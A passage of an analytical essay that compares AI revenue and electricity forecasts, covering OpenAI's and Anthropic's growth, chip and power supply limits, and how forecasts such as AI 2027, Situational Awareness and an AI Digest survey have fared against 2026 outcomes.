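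The IEA's projection, about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, is also far more modest than Huber and Mills's. Koomey was an outside reviewer of Spencer and Singh's report, although that doesn't mean he endorses its conclusions. Treating the Texas requests as a forecast would be much closer to the mistake Huber and Mills made in 1999.

### How much power OpenAI and Anthropic use

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates the computing capacity of the two leading developers in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with Dwarkesh. OpenAI began 2026 with about 2 GW and Anthropic with slightly less, and he expects each to have more than 5 GW by the end of the year. He also says they are taking about 30% of the 30 GW that the world is adding in 2026, which would bring their combined total to about 13 GW.

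These estimates allow a rough calculation of revenue per gigawatt.

| | Combined run rate | Combined computing | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | just under 4 GW | about $8 billion |
| Late 2026 | $131 billion (October) | 10–13 GW (end of year) | $10–13 billion |

The late-2026 result is probably somewhat low because it divides October's revenue by December's computing. Even so, the two developers' revenue growth this year seems to have come mostly from using more computing and less from earning more per gigawatt. Their power use has grown far faster than the 16% a year projected for all data centers.

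Patel's figure for Anthropic's revenue is much higher, at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, but it apparently covers only the computers that serve customers, while the table also includes those that train new models. Anthropic's accounts give the figure some support. Patel puts the cost of computing at about $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, and Anthropic spent 15% to 40% of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026, depending on what that share includes. That implies revenue of about $25 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt.

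Dwarkesh suggests that the two developers could have about 100 GW between them in 2028 if each keeps tripling its computing every year. Patel calls that "a very aggressive goal", because they would have to buy 70% to 80% of the computing the world adds that year and pay much higher prices for it. He expects the world to add about 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. If the two developers took 45% of the 2027 addition and half of the 2028 addition, they would have about 70 GW.

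Either total is hard to reconcile with the IEA's projection that AI-focused data centers worldwide will use 465 TWh in 2030, an average of only 53 GW. Spencer and Singh also cite analysts who think memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, half of what Patel expects for 2027. Patel's figure may include cooling and other equipment that the 25 GW leaves out, but that would explain only part of the difference.

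Actual electricity use should show which forecast is closer. Patel's figures for 2026 to 2028 add up to 150 GW of new computing capacity. Even at half power on average, that capacity would use about 660 TWh a year. If existing data centers used as much as they did in 2025, the world total would pass 1,100 TWh in 2029.

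## Can revenue growth be extrapolated to a transformed economy?

If AI revenue keeps growing at recent rates, sometime between 2028 and 2032 it will reach levels that seem to require a transformed economy. If growth slows the way it usually does for young industries, reaching those levels could take until around 2040.

Forecasts of this kind rest on two premises. The growth premise is that revenue will keep multiplying at a certain rate. The threshold premise is that AI could earn a certain amount only if it had transformed the economy or was about to. The date then follows from a formula:

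years left = log(threshold ÷ current revenue) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Because the projection assumes exponential growth, its date depends much more on the growth rate than on the revenue threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $131 billion in October 2026. If that tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in about four years, and doubling the threshold to $20 trillion would add only seven or eight months. If it grew 50% a year instead, reaching $10 trillion would take almost 11 years.

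### Erdil: the value of remote work

Ege Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, set the threshold at what the world pays for work that people can do from home. He estimated it in three steps:

1. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, and jobs that people can do from home pay 46% of wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so the world figure would be about $30 trillion.
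3. Most other countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowered it to $20 trillion.

Erdil then projected when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level, choosing Nvidia because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to the whole industry. In April 2025, he calculated that this would take seven to eight years if revenue kept growing at a constant rate. He considered that too fast and preferred a projection in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less.

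By November 2026 Nvidia's revenue run rate was $463 billion, and another 5.4 doublings would bring it to about $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, that would take 5.4 years. If the growth rate instead fell 30% after each doubling, it would take about 14 years. The first doubling would take one year, the next four would take 1.4, 2.0, 2.9 and 4.2 years, and the remaining 0.4 of a doubling would take 2.6 years.

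Nvidia's growth hasn't slowed since Erdil wrote. The company was then adding about $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter, and over the past year it added nearly $60 billion each quarter. It forecasts about 75% growth in its next fiscal year, or 0.8 of a doubling, so a slowdown may be starting.

A bigger problem is that Nvidia sells chips, while the $20 trillion is what employers pay for finished work. By Cahn's rule of thumb, end users have to pay about four times what the chips cost. If they paid $20 trillion for AI, Nvidia's share would be closer to $5 trillion. The table adds a version using that $5 trillion figure and two that start from Exponential View's estimate of AI industry revenue. One of those two uses the 4.2-fold growth in that revenue over the past year, and the other uses the 2.4-fold rate at which OpenAI and Anthropic were growing in the autumn.

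| Starting point and first-year growth | Threshold | Doublings left | Date with steady growth | Date if growth falls 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, $463 billion, doubling | $20 trillion | 5.4 | 2032 | 2040 |
| Nvidia, $463 billion, doubling | $5 trillion | 3.4 | 2030 | 2032 |
| AI industry, $345 billion, 4.2-fold | $20 trillion | 5.9 | 2029 | 2034 |
| AI industry, $345 billion, 2.4-fold | $20 trillion | 5.9 | 2031 | about 2040 |

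Erdil's conclusion that automation is decades away depends a good deal on his choice of Nvidia and of the full $20 trillion. The other choices mostly put automation in the 2030s, even with the slowdown he assumes.

The threshold also assumes that AI would cost as much as the people it replaced. If it did the same work for a tenth of the wages, remote work could be fully automated at $2 trillion of AI revenue, only 2.5 doublings from today. Erdil replies that AI loses its cost advantage as tasks get harder. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at long research tasks. He expects the first systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much computing as the brains of the people they replace. He may be right, but those systems might not stay expensive for long, because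 AI prices have been falling fast.

### Greenblatt: ten dollars of output per dollar of revenue

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a different threshold in response to Erdil. He guessed that AI adds about ten times as much to GDP as AI companies earn, because their customers keep most of the value. By that estimate, AI would account for 20% of American GDP, about $6 trillion, once American customers were paying AI companies $600 billion a year.

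Greenblatt put AI companies' 2025 revenue at about $20 billion, half of it from the United States, and noted that it had roughly tripled each year. At that rate, U.S. revenue would grow from $10 billion to $600 billion in a little under four years, so he projected a date of early or mid-2029. He gave this about a 35% chance before 2030 and said he didn't particularly like the method.

Revenue has since exceeded Greenblatt's projected path. Half of $131 billion is about $65 billion, and tripling from there reaches $600 billion in late 2028. But the multiplier of ten is a guess, and Greenblatt also mentioned three and five as alternatives. The last row is for comparison.

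| Added GDP per dollar of revenue | AI's implied share of American GDP today | American revenue needed for 20% | Date if revenue triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.9% | $0.6 trillion | Late 2028 |
| $5 | 1.0% | $1.2 trillion | Mid-2029 |
| $3 | 0.6% | $2 trillion | Late 2029 |
| $1 | 0.2% | $6 trillion | Late 2030 |

The second column can be used to check the guess. A multiplier of ten implies that AI already adds almost 2% to American GDP, or about 5% if the calculation uses the whole industry's revenue. Furman's doubts about productivity gains so far fit a multiplier of three better than ten. Greenblatt says that GDP measures value poorly, and he could argue that it misses much of AI's value. That wouldn't justify a threshold stated as a share of GDP, because GDP will probably still miss such value in 2029.

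Even so, cutting the multiplier from ten to one delays the date by only about two years, so Greenblatt's conclusion depends mainly on whether revenue keeps tripling.

### Larsen: tenfold growth until AGI

Thomas Larsen, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put forward a bolder argument in early 2026. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he loosely defines as the point when AI research would slow down more if the AIs disappeared than if the human researchers did. He reasons from two premises:

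- Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may continue to do so.
- The leading AI company will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.

Tenfold annual growth would take Anthropic's revenue to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates. Larsen takes the argument seriously but calls the first premise dubious.

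Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster this year than that premise implies. Tenfold annual growth from $9 billion would have brought it to about $61 billion by the end of October, and it reached $81 billion. But most of that growth came before August. At the pace of the last three months, about 2.4-fold a year, Anthropic would pass $100 billion in early 2027 but not reach $10 trillion until 2032.

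Earlier signs of a slowdown turned out to be misleading. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing sevenfold a year since the previous July, rather than tenfold, and that its growth might have started to slow. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in one quarter.

The second premise is open to question because $100 billion in annual revenue is ordinary for a large company. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota $330 billion. Defenders reply that Walmart mostly sells things people would have bought elsewhere, while an AI company has to offer something new. This is only partly true, because AI also takes sales from older software.

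Very high revenue would be stronger evidence of AGI if it came soon. If one company earned $10 trillion by 2029, there would have been little time to build products around mediocre models and reorganize whole industries, so the models themselves would have to be extraordinarily capable. The same revenue in 2040 would be much weaker evidence, because an AI only slightly better than today's might earn that much if it had ten years to spread through the economy.

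### Is the argument circular?

One critic compared Larsen's argument to that of someone who sees a puppy double in size over a few weeks and predicts that it will soon be bigger than any dog in history. Because only a mutant could grow that big, the person concludes that the puppy must be a mutant.

If no company can earn $10 trillion without AGI, then someone who gives AGI by 2028 a 10% chance can't consistently give Anthropic more than a 10% chance of earning $10 trillion by then. Extrapolating past revenue growth doesn't change that, unless the person has a reason to expect the growth to continue.

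The usual reply to comparing AI revenue growth with a puppy's growth is that people know how big dogs get. Nobody knows of a similar limit for AI, which could in principle do any paid work. Past revenue is also a fact that people can accept without assuming AGI.

The argument's logic is sound, but its growth premise needs separate support. Stefan Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, puts the burden of proof on people who expect growth to slow dramatically. Commenting on the essay, Yarrow Bouchard objected that a driver who extrapolated from stepping on the accelerator would predict eventually exceeding the speed of light. Bouchard thinks a forecast needs an account of what causes the growth. That seems right. Revenue can grow because models improve, more people use them, there are more chips, or each chip earns more, and these causes run out at different times.

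### How soon does growth usually slow?

Josh You of Epoch AI, replying to Bouchard, quoted data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies. Once their revenue passes $50 million, their growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Erdil's 30% is slightly below that range.

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't followed this pattern. According to You and Bye, their combined run rate rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later, or 2.2 doublings in 12 months. The next 2.1 doublings, to $131 billion, took ten months. If growth had fallen 30% with each doubling, those doublings would have taken about 25 months.

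The autumn slowdown looks more normal. It was even steeper than the slowdowns ICONIQ's companies usually experience, though three months is a short time to judge by.

In May 2026, before this slowdown, You said Anthropic's growth had ruled out the possibility that language models were just another advance like the internet or smartphones, each of which brings its leading companies about $1 trillion a year. The claim has held up reasonably well, though "ruled out" is strong. If the two developers' revenue growth starts at its autumn pace and slows by 30% with each doubling, their combined annual revenue would still reach $1 trillion in about three and a half years.

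Erdil's best historical example is the internet. Internet companies' worldwide revenue grew from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, almost ten doublings in ten years. Growth then slowed about tenfold. Revenue is still below $10 trillion, which Erdil counts as at most two further doublings after inflation.

The AI industry, at $345 billion a year, would have to double a little more than once to reach the size the internet was when its growth collapsed, or about twice after adjusting for inflation. If AI followed the same path, its growth would slow within the next couple of years, far short of Erdil's $20 trillion. The internet is only one case, and its slowdown followed a stock market crash that cut off funding. But AI companies also depend on investors, so the comparison isn't easy to dismiss.

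The internet is also evidence against low revenue thresholds. If internet companies now earn several trillion dollars a year, an industry can reach that size without being transformative. But much of their revenue comes from selling ordinary goods online. The same amount of AI revenue might be stronger evidence of transformation if it replaced wages.

### Better models or more users?

Greenblatt doubts that AI will follow the usual S-curve, because he thinks its revenue grows mostly through improvements in the technology. You and Bye also distinguish progress (better models) from diffusion (more use of existing models).

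Suppose a developer's revenue rises from $100 to $400 in a year. If nearly all of the $400 pays for tasks that last year's model could do, the growth came from diffusion, and it will level off once everyone who wants the product has it. If $300 pays for tasks that last year's model failed at, most of the growth came from progress, and it can continue as long as models improve and valuable tasks remain.

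In practice the two are mixed, since each better model can start its own S-curve. Stacked S-curves look like steady exponential growth until the next one fails to start. Coding agents began such a curve in late 2025. You and Bye suggest the next might come from agents that can take on large projects or do other kinds of office work.

Developers could separate the two by running last year's model on a sample of this year's paid tasks and counting how many it fails. The public evidence is less direct:

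- More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This points to progress, although some customers switch to the newest model for work that the old one did well enough.
- Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, so some of the growth is plainly diffusion.
- Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, so old abilities bring in less revenue unless their use grows just as fast.
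- OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, valued at the prices customers pay, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They already had access and knew the tools, so slow adoption is a poor explanation. They don't pay those prices themselves, however.

Together these suggest that progress was the larger cause in 2026. A pause in model improvement would test this more cleanly. You and Bye expect revenue would keep growing for a while through diffusion alone. If the two developers pass $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then stops completely, You and Bye still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually. On that view, diffusion could roughly triple revenue from there, but it couldn't produce the increase of 60 times or more needed to reach $20 trillion.

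### Revenue per chip

In 2025 Erdil estimated that AI revenue per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT's release, even though models had improved dramatically. He divided the industry's revenue, in the low tens of billions of dollars, by its computing power, equal to a few million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and got about $10,000 a year for each H100. That is close to the world's average output per person.

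Newer data allow an update. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Anthropic had 1.19 million at the end of 2025, up from 209,000 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The October 2026 rows are rougher because they assume that the two developers' computing power is growing four- to fivefold this year and the world's is growing 2.5- to threefold from about 16 million H100-equivalents in use.

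| | Run rate ($ billion) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2024 | 6.5 | 0.6 | $10,900 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2025 | 30 | 2.9 | $10,200 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | 131 | 9–11 | $12,000–14,000 |
| AI industry, October 2026 | 345 | 34–40 | $9,000–10,000 |

Erdil's finding held through 2025, and it still seems to hold for the industry as a whole. The two leading developers probably earned somewhat more per chip in 2026, but the increase is within the uncertainty of the chip estimates.

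OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending suggests that Anthropic was responsible for the increase. Anthropic's revenue was about 68 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This fell to $1.71 in the third quarter, when it spent nearly $10 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You). OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was about 1.3 times what it had spent on computing that year. Its latest annualized revenue is about equal to the $50 billion it planned to spend in 2026.

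If each chip keeps earning about $10,000, revenue can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Reaching $20 trillion would take two billion H100-equivalents, more than 50 times as many as the world has now. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, those chips would draw about 2,200 gigawatts, two-thirds of the world's average electricity use. Chips become 30% to 40% more efficient each year, so by about 2030 the same computing power might need only a fifth as much power, which would still be far more than the IEA expects data centers to use.

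### The limit set by computing supply

Larsen recognized that chips posed a problem for his argument. If Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold a year while its computing power triples, each unit of computing has to earn 3.3 times as much as the year before. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a 2026 post on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's blog, gives three ways this could happen: developers could use more of their chips to serve customers, keep a higher margin on each sale, or pay more for computing and pass on the cost.

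OpenAI can't keep increasing revenue for long by devoting a larger share of its computing to customers. It used about a quarter of its computing budget to serve them in 2024 and probably at least half by 2026, so it could at most double that share, and only by giving up research and training.

Higher margins have already contributed a lot to revenue growth. A developer with a 40% margin earns $1.67 for each dollar it spends on serving customers, and one with an 80% margin earns $5. Patel estimates that Anthropic's margin rose from 40% to at least 80% between 2025 and 2026, although broader measures of its costs give a lower margin. Increasing revenue per dollar of serving costs another 3.3-fold would require a margin of 94%, and doing so again would require more than 98%. Competitors would have a strong incentive to undercut such prices.

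The remaining possibility is that computing becomes more expensive, and there is some evidence of this. Patel estimates that the short-term price of computing is at least 40% above its February low. Jaime Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that, earlier in the year, Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours and OpenAI began closing its video product Sora.

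Chipmakers can't easily respond to higher prices. Patel breaks the yearly tripling of AI computing power into three factors:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (factory capacity taken from other products) ≈ 3

The last factor, AI's growing share of manufacturing output, will soon stop adding to growth. AI is due to take 86% of the output of one of the most advanced manufacturing processes by the end of 2027, up from 60%. Without this factor, computing power would grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

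OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the world's total AI computing power grows for a while, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the total at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

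Money is a less immediate constraint. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building plan that Anthropic announced when its run rate was below $9 billion. But Anthropic's contracts don't suggest that it is counting on tenfold growth. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend about $448 billion under existing commitments before the end of 2030. That averages a little over $100 billion a year, less than three times its current spending on computing, though it can still sign more contracts.

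The best reply to the supply objection is that raw chip counts understate supply. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Forecasters have also underestimated how much revenue a developer can earn from limited computing power. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) doubted a straight-line forecast of $100 billion in revenue for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI, partly because Anthropic had fewer chips. By the end of October, Anthropic had reached $81 billion and OpenAI $50 billion, each using its own method of counting.

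The supply limit is therefore a strong objection to Larsen's tenfold growth and a weaker one to Greenblatt's tripling. It is only a slight objection to growth of 50% or 100% a year, which the supply of chips could support without any increase in revenue per chip.

The limit would also loosen if AI became much more capable. Patel calculates that a chip able to do the work of a software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times its current price. If half the world's H100-equivalents earned that much, AI revenue would be $4 trillion to $5 trillion. One reader of his post objected that this applies only where thinking is the bottleneck. A new drug still has to go through human trials, however quickly AI designs it. Adding tens of millions of AI engineers might also reduce the value of each one. Still, a sharp rise in revenue per chip would be better evidence of transformation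 than another year of revenue growth from buying more chips.

### Would human-level AI already earn trillions?

Dwarkesh Patel looks at the level of revenue instead of its growth in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he argues that companies would gladly spend trillions on AI if it could do those workers' jobs. AI developers earned far less, so he concludes that their models must have lacked important abilities.

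He put the gap at "4 orders of magnitude", a factor of 10,000. That was too high even then, because a combined run rate of about $30 billion would have implied wages of $300 trillion, more than twice the output of the world economy. The next table uses Erdil's figure of $20 trillion for remote work.

| | Run rate | $20 trillion is larger by a factor of | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2025 | $30 billion | 670 | 2.8 |
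| OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | $131 billion | 150 | 2.2 |
| AI industry, October 2026 | $345 billion | 58 | 1.8 |

If knowledge workers earn $50 trillion instead, each gap becomes about 2.5 times larger. Patel's reasoning still holds after the correction, since a gap of 58 or 150 times still needs explaining. But the gap is closing faster than he expected. He predicted that models would bring in hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, and the industry has already reached that level.

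Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this overlooks why human workers are valuable, which is that they pick up such tasks from experience and feedback, without anyone having to build a separate training program for every small task in every laboratory.

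The standard reply is that companies adopt new technology slowly, however good it is. Patel calls this "cope". He notes that skilled immigrants start work soon after they arrive, and argues that a human-level AI should fit in even faster. It could read a company's documents in minutes, and an employer who liked one copy could add a thousand more without risking a bad hire.

The comparison works well for a single job and less well for a whole economy. An immigrant takes a position that already exists, with a manager and clear legal responsibility. Replacing a department with AI means redesigning its work and deciding who is responsible for mistakes, the slow steps that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize. Competition could also push the price of AI labor far below human wages, so AI could do much of the world's work and still generate much less than $20 trillion in revenue.

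A chip shortage alone wouldn't explain the gap. By Patel's own figure for software engineers, existing chips could generate trillions in revenue if each did the work of one person, or less if an AI worker needed several chips.

Low revenue is stronger evidence against human-level AI the longer companies have had to adopt it. It would be very weak evidence if such a system had been released last month. But if companies had been able to buy it for three years and were still spending only a few hundred billion dollars, slow adoption would be an implausible explanation. Most models on sale in late 2026 are less than a year old, so current revenue is better evidence of what earlier models lacked than of what the newest can do.

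## What revenue path does each view predict, and which fits so far?

AI company revenue has kept up with the forecasts of people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, and in 2026 it passed most of those forecasts. This supports their view less than it seems to, because revenue would be fairly similar until about 2028 even if growth slowed as it ordinarily does.

### The figures in AI 2027

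*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company that uses its AI to speed up its own research. By the end of 2027, the company's systems are much better than the best people at every kind of intellectual work.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates OpenBrain's finances. It starts from OpenAI's revenue of about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024. It then assumes that growth will slow only slightly, from 3.5-fold in 2025 to 3.1-fold in 2027, because companies will pay high prices for agents that can replace remote workers.

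OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead, so the table compares it with OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. An asterisk marks a rough estimate.

| | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue in 2025 | $14 billion | $13.1 billion (OpenAI) |
| Its run rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | $20–21 billion (OpenAI) |
| Its revenue in 2026 | $45 billion | $53 billion* (Anthropic) |
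| Its run rate at the end of 2026 | $50–55 billion | $81 billion in October (Anthropic) |
| Its value in April 2026 | $1 trillion | $965 billion in May (Anthropic) |
| Its value in December 2026 | $2.5–3 trillion | $1.75 trillion on November 19 (Anthropic) |
| World spending on AI data centers, 2025 | $400 billion | $260 billion* at the four largest cloud companies |
| World spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | $570–590 billion* at the same four companies |

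Some of these predictions come from the forecasters' later descriptions of their scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the $18 billion, $55 billion and $2.5 trillion figures. The $1 trillion and $3 trillion figures are in reader comments on Steve Newman's newsletter, Second Thoughts, where two of the scenario's authors joined the discussion.

The estimate of Anthropic's 2026 revenue is the $33.2 billion the company booked in the first nine months plus a fourth quarter at October's pace. If partners keep 20% to 30% of their sales, the total after subtracting their share would be about $46 billion to $48 billion, still slightly above the prediction.

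Anthropic is roughly half a year ahead of the scenario. Dean cites a projection that OpenBrain's run rate would reach $100 billion in mid-2027. If the run rate rose steadily from $55 billion to $100 billion, it would pass $81 billion in late April 2027. Anthropic reached that level in October 2026. Its lead is four or five months if only net revenue is counted. OpenAI, the company Dean used as a starting point, is only about level with the prediction, at $50 billion in late November.

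Investment is also on or ahead of schedule. The four cloud companies' investment alone nearly matches the prediction for the whole world in 2026, without counting Oracle, the neoclouds or any Chinese company.

Two figures in the web version of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* can mislead anyone who checks the forecast. It gives OpenBrain's 2026 revenue as $35 billion, while Dean's supplement gives $45 billion. It also gives "global AI capex" in 2026 as $1 trillion, but that figure covers the cost of all the AI computers in use, including those from earlier years, so it shouldn't be compared with one year's capital expenditure.

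### How the forecasters graded themselves

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project scored the scenario's predictions by their pace. A pace of 50% means that the real world moved half as fast as the scenario. Averaging across categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, or about 65% overall. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, but the forecasters trusted that number less because seven of the 15 were about computing power. At 65% of the pace, the surge in AI abilities that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

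Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's schedule, and valuation was well behind it. OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company in the scenario. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, explained on Second Thoughts that their 80% score for AI companies' finances was the average of the scores for revenue and valuation. Valuation moved at 44% of the predicted pace, so revenue must have moved at about 116%.

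Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, added in the same discussion that revenue had kept rising since the grading and was now higher than predicted. Lifland thought valuations had roughly caught up too. In an August update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%.

By late November, valuation had again fallen behind the scenario, even though revenue was ahead of it. In the scenario, the leading company is worth about 45 times its revenue run rate at the end of 2026. Anthropic was worth about 22 times its October run rate after its first day of trading. OpenAI's ratio was similar in the summer, based on the $852 billion valuation in PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026). Kokotajlo and colleagues evidently expected investors to be paying for a coming transformation by now. Investors do pay a high price for AI revenue, but only about half as much as in the scenario.

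### Other forecasts with dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicting that one large technology company would reach an AI revenue run rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. Anthropic came closest, at $47 billion in late May and $65 billion at the end of July, so his forecast was a little under twice the actual figure. At its autumn pace, Anthropic would pass $100 billion around late January 2027, about seven months later than he predicted. That is a fairly small error for a forecast made when OpenAI was earning less than $4 billion a year.

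Aschenbrenner also expected AI investment to exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027. If the four largest cloud companies' capital expenditure reaches $1 trillion that year, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, about $850 billion of it would be for AI. Other companies could easily make up the difference.

OpenAI's own projections have varied more. When an interviewer suggested that OpenAI might earn $100 billion a year in 2028 or 2029, Sam Altman answered, "How about '27?" (Ma, 2025). If OpenAI starts 2027 at a run rate of $50 billion, its run rate would have to grow about 3.5-fold during the year for it to book $100 billion. It grew about 2.4-fold in the first eleven months of 2026. To reach a run rate of $100 billion at some point in 2027, OpenAI would only have to double its revenue.

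Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI projected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. That would mean growth of about 60% a year from its present run rate, to a total still below Toyota's revenue today. The projection is consistent with OpenAI being a very successful company in an economy roughly like today's.

OpenAI's management also expected a run rate of "$70 billion or more" at the end of 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Whether OpenAI is on course depends on whether management meant gross or net revenue, which it didn't specify. OpenAI's gross run rate had almost reached $70 billion in September, but its net run rate would have to grow 40% in December to reach that level. FutureSearch itself expected $63 billion to $68 billion, partly because it accepted the misleading report of 70% growth in the third quarter.

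In 2025, FutureSearch forecast a much lower run rate for OpenAI, $39 billion in mid-2027. OpenAI passed that level by August 2026, about ten months early, but its run rate is still within FutureSearch's wide 80% confidence interval of $11 billion to $70 billion.

Accounting also affects whether a forecast by Epoch AI appears correct. Epoch extrapolated the two developers' revenue growth and expected Anthropic to overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. By the companies' own figures, it did. With revenue counted gross for both, they were still nearly level in September.

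### A survey that underestimated revenue

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results and found that even this group had underestimated revenue by nearly half.

| | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
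|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts' baseline is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

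About half of the error on revenue came from an outdated starting value. AI Digest gave forecasters an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion they saw, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion. The rest of the error, from $22 billion to $30.4 billion, came from underestimating growth.

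Some forecasters may also have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year. That probably wasn't the main problem, because only two of the 33 written explanations clearly contain this mistake. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before.

AI Digest has run another survey for 2026, which it can't score until the year is over.

### Why did revenue run ahead of capability?

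In the AI Futures Project's February grading, revenue was ahead of the scenario while several measures of AI's abilities were behind. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The lowest grade, 17% of the predicted pace, was for uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research.

That 17% makes progress look slower than it was. The forecasters say they overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start, and that the speedup has since grown about as fast as they expected. Suppose they had estimated a 20% speedup at the start and predicted 50% a year later, but then decided that the true figures were zero and 30%. The speedup would have grown by 30 percentage points, as predicted, but measured from their original 20%, it would have grown by only 10, a third of the expected progress.

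The AI Digest survey is further evidence that lagging capability isn't the full explanation. Its forecasters were close on several benchmarks and too low on others, but revenue was nearly double what they expected. So people also underestimated how much customers would pay for a given level of ability.

Kokotajlo thinks revenue reflects real-world ability fairly directly, so AI may be more useful than the lagging measures indicate. Epoch AI similarly suggests that AI may be becoming useful faster than even people with short timelines predicted.

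Newman compares revenue with benchmark scores instead of forecasts. When OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $60 billion, he called that extremely high for such a young technology but surprisingly low for AI as capable as the benchmarks implied. He attributes the gap to the difficulty of fitting AI into a business and to weaknesses that benchmarks miss. His view doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's, since revenue can be above a forecast and still far below what truly human-level AI would earn.

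A third explanation is that high revenue needed less capability than forecasters assumed. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) worked out how the leading company might reach about $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027, as AI 2027 required. Agents, including ones that could do whole jobs, would have to bring in $62.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. FutureSearch ruled out major growth from direct access to models, which customers pay for by usage.

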